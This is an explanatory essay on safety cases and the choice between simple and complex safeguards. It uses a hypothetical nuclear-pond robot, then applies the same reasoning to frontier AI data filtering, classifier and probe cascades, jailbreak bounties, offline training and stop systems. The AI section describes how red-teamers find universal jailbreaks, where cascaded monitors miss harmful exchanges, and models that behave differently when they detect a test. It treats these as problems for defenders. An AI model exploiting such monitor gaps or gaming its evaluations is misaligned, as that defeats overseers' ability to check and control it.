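Delay can easily do more harm than choosing the less effective measure. One month of unprotected operation means about 0.17 expected collisions, which is more than the number of extra collisions the rule-based system would prevent in 20 years compared with the whiskers. The UK government has told the nuclear sector to treat time as a risk factor in its own right. Where further mitigation would bring only a marginal benefit, it wants organisations to record that judgement and proceed. This is good advice for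 the pond robot, provided the site has an adequate measure in place. ONR doesn't generally accept a temporary increase in risk just because it will be short, so a site couldn't justify running the robot unprotected for a month on that basis alone.

The temporary measure could become permanent. After three years with the whiskers, a manager might point out that most of the risk has gone and that the rule-based system now looks like poor value. The site's managers can guard against this by choosing the final measure first, setting a date for it, and including the whiskers in the cost of the whole plan. They should reopen the decision only if they learn something new about the risk or the technology. The drop in risk from the whiskers doesn't count as new, because the managers knew to expect it when they made the plan.

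### Signs that somebody chose first

NOPSEMA warns operators not to use the safety case simply to "sell" the chosen design. The safety case should also discuss the merits of the different options. A reviewer can often tell when a team chose its favourite before comparing the options. The list of options may contain one serious design and several that nobody would build, such as a pond robot with no propellers. The team may have relaxed the requirement shortly after the favourite failed to meet it, or used a best guess for the favourite's probability of failure on demand and cautious figures for the alternatives.

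None of these signs proves that the choice is wrong. An experienced engineer may see at once that whiskers are the right answer and find the rest of the exercise tedious. A useful question for the team is what result would have changed its mind. For the closer whiskers, a good answer would be "an extra cost above £9,000". If nobody can name such a result, the analysis probably didn't influence the decision.

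This bias can favour complex measures as easily as simple ones. A group that has spent five years developing a navigation system will want to use it, while a maintenance manager who has had to repair one for years may prefer any alternative. The team could reduce both problems by agreeing the target, the disproportion factor and any scoring weights before it sees the results.

### When to accept the more complex measure

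A complex safety measure is most clearly justified when no simpler one is adequate. In the pond full of loose cables, the plain whiskers miss too many obstacles, and the money saved can't make up for that. The site should first check whether a simple change, such as removing the cables, would solve the problem. If not, it has good reason to pay for the rule-based system, probably with the whiskers as a backup.

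A site should also choose a complex measure over an adequate simpler one if the complex measure is safer and its cost isn't grossly disproportionate. In the pond with few cables, the rule-based system would be worth choosing over the closer whiskers only if it cost no more than about £26,000. Engineers can't develop it for a single robot at that cost. But if twenty sites shared a development cost of £200,000, each would pay £10,000 plus the price of its own equipment, which might keep the total within the limit.

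In either case, the evidence has to exist before the site relies on the measure. A plan to collect 46,000 successful demands doesn't support a pfd of 0.0001. The residual risk should include false alarms, interactions with other equipment and the chance that the tests missed something. The cost should include reverifying the system after each change and employing people who understand it for as long as it is in service.

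Finally, a site may want a complex system for reasons unrelated to safety. If the rule-based system saved £50,000 a year through fewer interrupted surveys, it would recover its extra £400,000 cost in eight years, and the cost test wouldn't prevent the site from buying it. But the site would still need an adequate safety measure. It could keep the whiskers and treat the new system as part of the robot's ordinary navigation, as long as the extra turns didn't send the robot towards the walls too often.

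## Recording the options and the reasons in the safety case

Suppose the site fits the closer whiskers and they wear out after 18 years. Whoever orders the replacements will need to know why the site didn't choose plain ones, how often it expected the robot to head for a wall, and whether anyone considered a foam bumper. The people who made the decision may have left by then, so the safety case has to contain the answers.

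According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), safety cases came about in response to several disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire in 1957, the Flixborough explosion in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988. British nuclear sites' licences now require a safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) describes a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A *claim* is a statement that people can show to be true or false, such as "the whiskers fail on no more than one approach in 400". *Evidence* is a set of facts, such as a log of test results. An *argument* explains why the facts support the claim. For the whiskers, the argument might be that the testers picked realistic obstacles at random, and that 1,840 approaches without a failure are enough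 for 99% confidence. Without that explanation, a reader couldn't judge what a long list of successful tests proves.

Nobody can test a claim as broad as "the robot is safe", so engineers break it into smaller ones. They might first refine it to "the robot has no more than 0.01 harmful collisions a year", then calculate that figure from the number of demands and the chance of failing on each. Test records can support both numbers directly. ONR doesn't prescribe a format, but many teams draw the argument as a diagram, most often in *Goal Structuring Notation*, which uses different shapes for claims, reasoning, evidence and context.

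The safety case needs a separate argument for the choice of measure. Tests can show that the whiskers meet their target, but not that a safer option would have cost too much. ONR therefore expects the safety case to document every option the site considered and justify the selection criteria. The safety case should also explain why each rejected option was either less effective than the chosen one or grossly disproportionate.

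### ONR's nine steps on paper

ONR's outline of a good optioneering process has nine steps, and the last two consist of writing things down. For the robot, the site might record the following:

| Step | What the site might record |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the problem | The robot may hit the pond's structure or contents |
| 2. Identify stakeholders | Pond operators, maintenance staff, radiation protection advisers, regulators |
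| 3. Establish a study team | Each member's name and expertise, including someone who will maintain the robot |
| 4. Identify requirements and constraints | No more than 0.01 harmful collisions a year; the survey must cover the whole pond |
| 5. Identify options | Every option, including partial ones and combinations |
| 6. Select factors | Collisions, doses to workers, cost, waste, time to install |
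| 7. Evaluate options | The estimates for each option, with their evidence |
| 8. Produce a study report | The comparison, its uncertainties and any disagreements |
| 9. Record the decision and rationale | Who decided, when, what and why |

Partial options belong in step 5 because rejecting a whole measure doesn't settle whether part of it is practicable. The order of the steps also helps reviewers. If the team recorded and dated its factors before it had any results, a reviewer can be fairly sure that it didn't choose them to favour an option it already preferred.

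### The published case for the pond robot

The 2023 paper by Anderson and Dennis summarises a much longer safety case that Anderson put online. The main claim is that the robot is adequately safe to map the pond without an operator intervening. One branch under this claim covers the choice of a robot and includes *Claim C1.2.1.1 The operations are justified*, which depends on an argument that begins "The optioneering study shows that...". The other branch, *Argument A1.2.2 All relevant safety requirements have been identified*, divides into four claims: people at the site know the hazards and have a strategy for each, the safety requirements are correct, the robot meets them, and a proper management system governs its use.

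The whiskers and the rule-based system are several levels further down the second branch, below a claim about managing the collision hazard. Three arguments support this claim, one for each method and one about recovery if the safety function fails. Anderson and Dennis expected a real site to delete one method or combine the two. The case therefore contains two ways to support the claim but no comparison between them.

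Most of the reasoning about options concerns whether to use a robot at all. The main reasons for using one in *Argument A1.2 Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP) to operate* are that sediment would make a camera hung from a crane ineffective, and that a good survey would reduce the time workers spend around the pond during the clean-up. The drawbacks include splashing pond water up to a metre beyond the edge and turning the robot into radioactive waste. One sentence covers the choice of collision guard, and it states that optioneering found the designs to be the most appropriate.

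Because the robot is hypothetical, many details are placeholders. The depth of the survey is "<nnn>", and a note marks where to add figures on how much better the survey would be. Placeholders are fine in a template, but the template also contains the conclusion that any further mitigation would be disproportionately expensive, although nobody has done the study. According to the same page, however, ONR might consider it practicable to add the whiskers to the rule-based system. A site that adapts the template should leave out the conclusion until it has made its own comparison.

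The online case also gives reliability figures, assuming up to two collision demands and two splash demands a year. Method 1 has four redundant channels and a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001, which leaves 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004 accidents a year. Method 2 has a claimed pfd of 0.0003, which leaves 0.0012. Method 1, the cruder method, therefore leaves a third as much risk as Method 2.

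Both figures would be hard to defend. Anderson admits that the figure for the whiskers is difficult to attain, and suggests adding a short-range analogue sonar if an inspector challenges it. The figure for the rule-based system comes from claims of 0.0001 each for the sensor and the decision-making software, based on how the developers would build them. ONR accepts no pfd below 0.0001 for any computer-based system, yet the case puts this equipment in the lowest of the three safety classes.

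The number of demands also needs evidence. Method 2's figure of two demands a year depends on how often the image classifier fails. If the classifier sent the robot towards the structure 20 times a year, the collision risk would be ten times higher. The case therefore makes a claim for the classifier, even though it makes none according to the argument about the sensors' independence. A reviewer would find this claim by asking for the evidence behind "two a year".

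Slides from RAIN (2022), the research programme behind the case, raise the possibility that the site needs neither method. The energy of a collision is ½mv², so a hypothetical 30-kilogram robot moving at half a metre a second would have 3.75 joules, about as much as a bag of sugar dropped from knee height. If analysis showed that such a blow couldn't damage the pond or its contents, the record could be very short.

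### Kelly's pattern for ALARP

Engineers often copy arguments from earlier safety cases, sometimes without noticing that the circumstances have changed. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid proposed writing down successful arguments as templates, with notes on when to use them. Kelly's 1997 ALARP template is still in the Safety Critical Systems Club's catalogue.

The template sorts hazards into three groups and requires a different argument for each:

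1. For intolerable risks, the author must show that none remain. If the site never had any, its list of hazards is enough. Otherwise, the author shows that the site has eliminated each hazard or moved its risk into a lower group, where it needs that group's argument.
2. For tolerable risks, the author either shows that the hazard has gone or supports three claims: the hazard has to be there because it comes with some benefit, the site has taken measures to reduce the risk, and reducing it further would require disproportionate expense.
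3. For negligible risks, the author only has to show that they are negligible.

Suppose the pond collision is in the tolerable group. The benefit is the survey, and the measure is the closer whiskers. The rejected options go under the third claim, because each is a further risk reduction that the site has declined. Kelly warns that the definitions of the three groups must leave no gaps, and that a team without an agreed stopping point may put very different amounts of effort into similar risks.

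The template needs two changes for a British site. The duty to reduce risks to ALARP has no lower limit, so even negligible risks need at least a brief explanation of why nothing more is practicable. The third claim depends on the order of purchases, so the record has to compare the options as they stood before the site bought anything.

Kelly's template is also brief about the measure itself. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) adds more detail. For each design change, the person writing the safety case shows that engineers identified the right requirements, implemented them and verified the result. In the paper's example, a train might leave with its doors open because several sensors have failed, and the design change is to use more robust sensors. Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of the approach with 18 master's students in six groups,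 and four groups could use it directly.

### A model entry for the robot

The following entry uses the invented figures from earlier sections, with some new ones for the tests. It starts with the options:

| Option | Harmful collisions a year | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 2 | Rejected: analysis could not rule out damage to the fuel |
| Fixed cameras and no robot | 0 | Rejected: sediment would hide much of the pond |
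| Foam bumper | Not estimated | Rejected: a thick enough bumper would not fit between the fuel racks |
| Stop button | 0.2 | Not adequate alone; kept as a backup that earns no credit |
| Whiskers at the front only | 0.2 | Not adequate: one approach in ten is sideways or backwards |
| Plain whiskers | 0.0080 | Rejected: closer whiskers cost £5,000 more, and the site can justify £9,000 |
| Closer whiskers | 0.0050 | Selected |
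| Rule-based system | 0.021 | Not adequate: the evidence supports a pfd of only 0.01 |
| Closer whiskers and rule-based system | Between 0 and 0.0050 | Rejected: costs about £400,000 more, and the site can justify at most £15,000 |

The rest of the entry records the basis for the decision:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard and scope | The robot hits the structure or contents of this pond; dose to a worker below 2 millisieverts; valid for this robot for 20 years |
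| Requirement | No more than 0.01 harmful collisions a year; with two demands a year, a pfd of 0.005, including gaps in coverage |
| Criteria | Adequacy first, then the cost test, with a disproportion factor of 3 and £50,000 of harm per collision; agreed on 3 March, ten weeks before testing |
| Evidence on the whiskers | 1,840 approaches to randomly chosen obstacles without a failure, which supports a pfd of 0.0025 at 99% confidence, including gaps in coverage |
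| Evidence on demands | Ten demands in trials equivalent to five years of surveys: an average of two a year, and no more than 3.4 at 95% confidence |
| Residual risk | 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005 collisions a year, plus 0.001 from needless stops; 0.0095 in total if there are 3.4 demands a year; a separate assessment covers retrieving a stranded robot |
| Assumptions | Top speed of half a metre a second; no loose cables; a monthly test of every whisker; nobody runs the robot with the whiskers bypassed |
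| Owner | The pond operations manager, who must formally hand over to any successor |
| Events that reopen the decision | Six demands in a calendar year; any collision; any bypass; loose cables in the pond; a faster or heavier robot; a change in the legal test; at replacement, a proven rule-based system for less than about £26,000 |

The owner is a line manager because ONR wants owners to be directly responsible for safety and to understand the case and the limits it sets. A consultant can write the entry but can't make sure nobody bypasses the whiskers.

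The first trigger is a compromise. If the robot does average two demands a year, six or more will occur by chance in about one year in 60. A trigger of four would catch a deterioration sooner, but it would also go off by chance in about one year in seven, and people would probably start to ignore it.

### How records fail

Stephens and Round describe design projects that reached the ALARP demonstration with no record of their earlier safety decisions. The safety team had to search unrelated design documents and then work out a justification with the engineers who had made the choices. If a choice turned out to be wrong, by then the team could not seriously consider alternatives without missing the schedule. The engineers might also resist any suggestion that they had been wrong.

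Stephens and Round blame some of this on company procedures. Many were so elaborate that design engineers regarded ALARP as a job for specialists, who did it near the end of the project. The register in their own trial had only seven columns: a reference number, the topic, the source, the options, a summary of the argument, the decision and any actions. Even so, the engineers often raised issues as informal questions instead of following the procedure, and the safety team had to listen for decisions that nobody had reported.

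A site can also have a huge record that nobody uses. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with 14 servicemen on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), whose main lessons ONR reproduces for its inspectors, found serious problems with the aircraft's safety case. An employee who helped draw it up called the paperwork "bumpf". Operators at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, didn't know the original version existed, and the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's offices in Chadderton.

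Haddon-Cave thought many safety cases had the same faults. Outside consultants who might never have seen the equipment produced long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They set out to argue that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Auditors checked that the process had taken place without asking whether the argument was sound. A site could make all these mistakes with the robot. It could fill in every row of the model entry, file it, and never tell the supervisor that the calculation assumes the whiskers are always on.

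### Telling a comparison from a later justification

ONR has often seen ALARP arguments "tagged on" after the decision. A reviewer can check for this by finding the earliest document that mentions each rejected option. If all the rejected options first appear in the safety case, months after the site ordered the whiskers, the site probably compared them after it had decided. Meeting notes, sketches and requests for quotations are harder to invent later than a table of options.

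The reviewer can also trace a few important numbers back to their source. ONR warns of assumptions that enter a safety case without support and are treated as facts a few chapters later. In the model entry, the reviewer should be able to trace "two demands a year" to the log of the trials.

A safety case is more credible if some of its findings are unwelcome. ONR notes that expert judgement usually supports the existing design, although an honest set of judgements should sometimes call for more work. In Stephens and Round's trial, the ALARP assessment confirmed almost every recommendation from other disciplines' studies. The engineers may have made good choices, or the assessors may have been reluctant to disagree. A reviewer would have to read some of the individual arguments to find out which.

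A justification written after the choice was made can still be correct. A site that inherits a robot with whiskers and no paperwork should put the true date on its analysis and state that the original reasons are missing. It can then compare the options, and may well find that the whiskers were the right choice.

### Writing down why the argument might be wrong

Engineers call a reason to doubt a safety argument a *defeater*. Reviewers often raise good ones, but the reasoning can disappear once somebody has answered them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form with six questions. For the pond robot, a completed card might look like this:

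| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | The pfd of 0.0025, because sediment could make the microswitches stick |
| Why does it matter? | The testers used clean water |
| Who raised it? | A technician who maintains other equipment in the pond |
| When could it happen? | After several weeks in the water |
| Where? | On the lowest whiskers, near the pond floor |
| How will the site respond? | Test every whisker monthly and repeat some trials in dirty water; a switch could still stick between tests |

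The last answer includes the risk that remains after the response, which people can easily omit when they mark a problem as solved. The card lists a whisker sticking during a monthly test as another event that should lead the site to reopen the decision.

Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone that avoids other aircraft by combining radio signals, radar and cameras. The safety argument relied on the sensors compensating for one another's errors. But combining badly calibrated sensors made the errors worse, and in two of eight test flights the drone took evasive action late. The proposed remedy was to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but some of the drones couldn't use this remedy. A safety case that recorded only "sensor problem mitigated" would have hidden that limitation.

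A card's usefulness depends on the quality of the doubt it records. Gohar and colleagues complain that many published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records plenty of minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. They based the card format on 46 papers and demonstrated it on the drone and a molecular circuit made of DNA, but left studies with other users for later. Nobody yet knows whether reviewers find more mistakes with the cards than without them.

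### When the record is too long to check

Recording all this could make a safety case too complicated to understand, even when the site chose a measure such as whiskers because anyone can understand it. The published pond case has arguments with reference numbers 13 levels deep, for a hazard with a dose below 2 millisieverts. Haddon-Cave found safety diagrams several yards long, and cited Kelly's warning that colourful charts can make authors and readers overconfident.

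Cutting detail only partly solves the problem, because an argument can also be too abstract. Gleirscher and Carlan criticize arguments in which a single box refers to a large package of evidence. A reader can follow such an argument easily but can't check it.

The usual solution is to put the detail in layers. ONR expects the top document to make sense by itself and direct readers to the evidence underneath. Gohar and colleagues also keep their cards outside the main argument, because adding every doubt to the diagram quickly makes it unreadable. For the robot, the two tables of the model entry could be the top layer, with the test logs and cost estimates below. The supervisor would need only the assumptions and the events that reopen the decision.

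ONR also wants the depth of the study to match the risk, with more rigour where no relevant good practice exists. Stephens and Round applied this by estimating costs and risks only precisely enough to separate the options. The site can do the same with the combined system in the model entry. That system costs so much more than the justifiable amount that one line is enough to reject it, without modelling its software.

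If the depth of the record depends on the estimated risk, a team that underestimates a risk will also write too little about it. The site could reduce this danger by basing the depth on how bad the accident would be if every measure failed, since that usually depends less on disputed reliability figures. A collision with a dose below 2 millisieverts would then need a few pages, while a reactor protection system would need a full set of arguments, however low its designers thought the residual risk was.

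## Simple and complex safeguards for frontier AI models

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, also have to choose between simple and complex safety measures, which they usually call *safeguards*. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the AI governance research group GovAI, covers five kinds: filtering the training data, further training of the model, monitoring, restrictions on who may use the model, and evaluations before release. Developers have published enough about some of these safeguards to allow a comparison of simple and complex versions.

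### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from an enormous collection of text. For example, if a developer removes the documents about making viruses more dangerous, the model may never learn the subject. This safeguard matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove any filter that runs alongside the model.

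In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea by training a series of models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The simple filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 biological terms. The more complex filter sent those documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, and deleted only the ones it flagged as suspicious.

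| Filter | Score on hazardous biology | Score on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| Keywords only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The biology questions had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The unfiltered model scored 14.7 points above that. The keyword filter removed about two thirds of this margin, and the version with the classifier removed slightly less. The two filters differed by only 0.6 points, which is too small to mean much with about 1,900 questions, so the simple filter did as well on safety as the complex one.

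The keyword filter also deleted far more harmless text. The keywords caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but when the set included difficult web pages, only 44% of the documents they flagged were relevant. In the main training data, the keyword filter deleted 8.4% of all documents. When O'Brien and colleagues added a classifier that deleted only documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, the share fell to 0.9%. By that classifier's standard, about eight in nine of the keyword filter's deletions were unnecessary. The models in the table used a much more cautious setting.

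The lost text may explain why the keyword-only model did slightly worse on general tests. But some of the gap may be due to chance, because the model with the classifier also beat the unfiltered one, and filtering out biology probably doesn't improve general ability.

The whole two-stage filter used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model, so computation hardly affects the choice. The classifier is harder to verify because it gives only a score, whereas an engineer who wants to know why the keyword filter deleted a page can look for the keywords on it. A developer who doesn't need much biology could reasonably choose the keyword filter alone, but one with customers in medical research would have a good reason to add the classifier.

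Neither filter stops a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it in a prompt or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that *circuit breaking*, further training that disrupts how a model processes hazardous topics, partly filled this gap. No combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

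O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and that it fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking is probably also hard to filter, because it draws on ordinary programming skill, which appears throughout the data and which the developer wants to keep. If so, a better classifier wouldn't help much.

### Detecting misuse as it happens

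A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also check each conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system with two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated. Both were trained on artificial examples based on a written "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible content. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

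Anthropic's next version replaced most of this work with a much smaller device. As a language model processes each token, it produces a long list of internal numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b).

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe needs little compute because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized open model. A probe on that model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times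 as many.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems for blocking questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to look for ways past each one and counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
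|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a newer implementation of the 2025 design, so it refuses less traffic than the original. If this version still adds about 23% to the cost of running the model, the last system adds less than 1%.

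The saving comes from the order of the checks. Every conversation goes through the first check, but only the suspicious ones go through the second, so

average cost = cost of the first check + share escalated × cost of the second.

In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and escalates about 10% of traffic. With the large classifier's compute set at 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the average is about 0.055. That is an eighth as much, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

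A developer can also make a low-compute first check oversensitive, because the check doesn't refuse anything by itself. Out of a million exchanges, the probe sends about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system refuses 500. If the probe refused everything it flagged, the developer would refuse about 110 times as many exchanges.

The drawback is that the second check never sees what the first one misses. If the first misses a share m₁ of harmful exchanges and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the total missed is

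m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

If, to use invented figures, the first stage misses 2% of harmful cases and the second misses 5% of those that reach it, the cascade misses 6.9% overall, and even a perfect second stage would leave 2%. A developer using a cascade therefore has to set the first check to flag nearly everything that might be harmful. The pond robot's 1-out-of-2 voter, by contrast, misses less but raises more false alarms.

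The second stage in Anthropic's system averages the scores of the probe and a full classifier, with slightly more weight on the probe. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the combination did substantially better than either alone, because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers did. The student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment lacked that kind of diversity.

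Google DeepMind reached a similar design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which found that pairing a probe with a language model gave good accuracy with little compute. The paper also found that existing probes did badly on inputs much longer than their training data, so a low error rate on short conversations is weak evidence that a probe will work on long documents.

The last column of Anthropic's comparison is fairly reliable because it comes from large amounts of ordinary traffic. The vulnerability counts are much less certain. If the newest system were exactly as vulnerable as the 2025 design, there would still be about a 15% chance of a difference this large in its favour. The counts are too uncertain to distinguish the last three systems, and the rewards and test questions changed between trials. The main reasons to prefer the probe are therefore that it is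 far cheaper to run and shows no sign of being worse.

OpenAI uses the same arrangement to watch its own models during training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors on the model's internal activity check every token and pass anything worrying to a series of automated investigators, each using more computation than the last, which examine the whole sequence of actions. Staff are expected to pause the work if the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. That is probably far more than Anthropic's system uses, but investigating a long series of actions by an AI agent takes much more work than checking one answer.

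Developers can also restrict who gets the most dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI does by reserving some of its cybersecurity and life-science tools for vetted professionals. This needs no classifier, but the difficult part falls to whoever vets the applicants.

### Disconnecting models from the internet during training

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved frontier training to offline environments. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the move followed a series of incidents.

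The more sophisticated option is to allow some access and monitor it. The monitor has to determine whether each connection is harmless, which depends on the site, the data and the model's purpose. If no access is allowed, the monitor only has to detect whether a connection exists. The whiskers simplify the collision problem in the same way. Cutting off access also ranks above monitoring it in ONR's order of preference.

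The rule "no internet access" is easy to understand but complicated to put into practice. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits what the model's programs may do, a virtual machine separates them from the underlying computer, and an outer boundary cuts off the whole cluster from the internet. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service isn't enough to get out. It also uses its strongest models to attack the barriers, and these tests have found weaknesses. Showing that a large data centre follows the rule therefore takes continuous work.

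A separate system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. The output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. The pond robot's relay could similarly stop the propellers whenever the relay loses power.

Thirty-five seconds may be a long time for a large group of AI agents. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions before the stop took effect. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Until it does, the isolation has to prevent the kinds of harm that could happen during the delay.

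The measure covers only part of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes three stages, and 日本時事新聞 lists the main safeguards at each:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
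| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

*Alignment* here means training a model to behave as its developer intends. OpenAI doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm during research, partly because these models haven't finished their safety training. Isolation is most useful at this stage because it doesn't depend on how the model would behave with access to other systems. Staff later use the same model with the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, because it would be much less useful without them. Isolation, the simple measure, then no longer applies, so OpenAI has to rely on the complex measures to prevent harm.

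OpenAI writes that its stricter security has caused "great cost and delays", but it gives no figures. Without them, and without an estimate of the harm avoided, nobody outside the company can apply the cost test.

### Why these safeguards have no fixed failure rate

The statistical testing formula assumes that tests resemble real demands. That is reasonable for a fixed hazard such as a pond wall, but less so for an attacker, who searches for gaps in the safeguard, abandons methods that fail and repeats any that work.

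Suppose a classifier fails on one in 1,000 randomly chosen attacks. Someone who tries 1,000 independent attacks has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse the successful method and may share it, so the probability of failure on demand for attacks that use it is close to 1 until the developer fixes the problem. The 0.001 failure rate was correct for the test, but it doesn't predict how many attacks will succeed.

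The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is a more useful measure. Anthropic's testers looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which make a model answer forbidden questions across a whole subject. Against the 2025 design, they found four that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. They found one against the classifier that reads requests and answers together, after 100 hours. Nobody found one against the newest system in about 1,700 hours. Manufacturers rate safes similarly, by how long they withstand a skilled person with tools.

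These figures can also go out of date. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the system that combined a small classifier with a larger one, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. As such tools improve, a safeguard that once took 100 hours to defeat may take ten hours.

The same approach suits data filtering. Models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added later. The researchers accept that this isn't much in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Collecting suitable text may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and questions behind these tests cost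 more than $200,000 to make.

Another problem is that a probe is simple only in its arithmetic, a weighted sum that an engineer could check in an afternoon. The activations it sums come from a network that nobody fully understands, so nobody can list the circumstances in which the result will be wrong. The probe would therefore not count as a type A device under IEC 61508. The keyword filter is simple in a more useful way, because people can read both its rules and the documents it acts on.

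The probe also works with only one model, because its weights apply to that model's activations. The developer has to train and test a new probe for each new model. A full classifier is more complex but easier to transfer, because it reads ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that were guarding two different Claude models and didn't think the difference between the models had much effect.

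Even a safeguard that transfers to a more capable model needs new tests, because that model may do things the old tests didn't cover. Similarly, ONR accepts long experience with a microprocessor as evidence only for the same version of the chip.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. A pond robot approaches a wall the same way whether or not anyone is recording the result, but thousands of successful tests of an AI model might show only how it behaves when it detects a test. Under OpenAI's guidelines for training, teams should check whether a model does this.

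Finally, safeguards may fail together. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If the defending model and the contained one come from the same family, they may overlook the same weakness. Littlewood and Rushby's allowance for common problems would then dominate the calculation, and adding more barriers checked by the same model would do little to reduce it. Different models and independent human testers would help more, though Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that even they would share some mistakes.

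### What developers have to record

OpenAI has started to adopt the safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

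*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the guidelines in more detail. The safety case has to cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws and assesses the risk separately, and the people running the training have to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, access for auditors, and a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.

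These are good rules, and the dissent report addresses one of Haddon-Cave's main complaints about the Nimrod, that people set out to argue it was safe. But 卜 mentions no duty to record the options OpenAI rejected. A dissenter might point out that a monitor could miss something, but not ask why the team hadn't chosen a cruder measure that made the monitor less important.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who follow it should report to the EU's AI Office on the risks, their safeguards and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They should also record important decisions and their reasons for relying on particular methods. These records come closer to an option record, though a developer could give good reasons for its choice without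 listing the alternatives.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers areas including risk assessment, mitigation and reports on models. OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to released models, and to internal models only in some cases involving attempts to evade oversight. The decision to train offline would therefore depend more on the September guidelines.

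GovAI's review is research, so it imposes no duties. But it describes current practice, evidence and limitations for each of its five kinds of safeguard, which would make it a useful starting point for a list of options. None of the three appears to require the full record of rejected options that ONR expects from a nuclear site.

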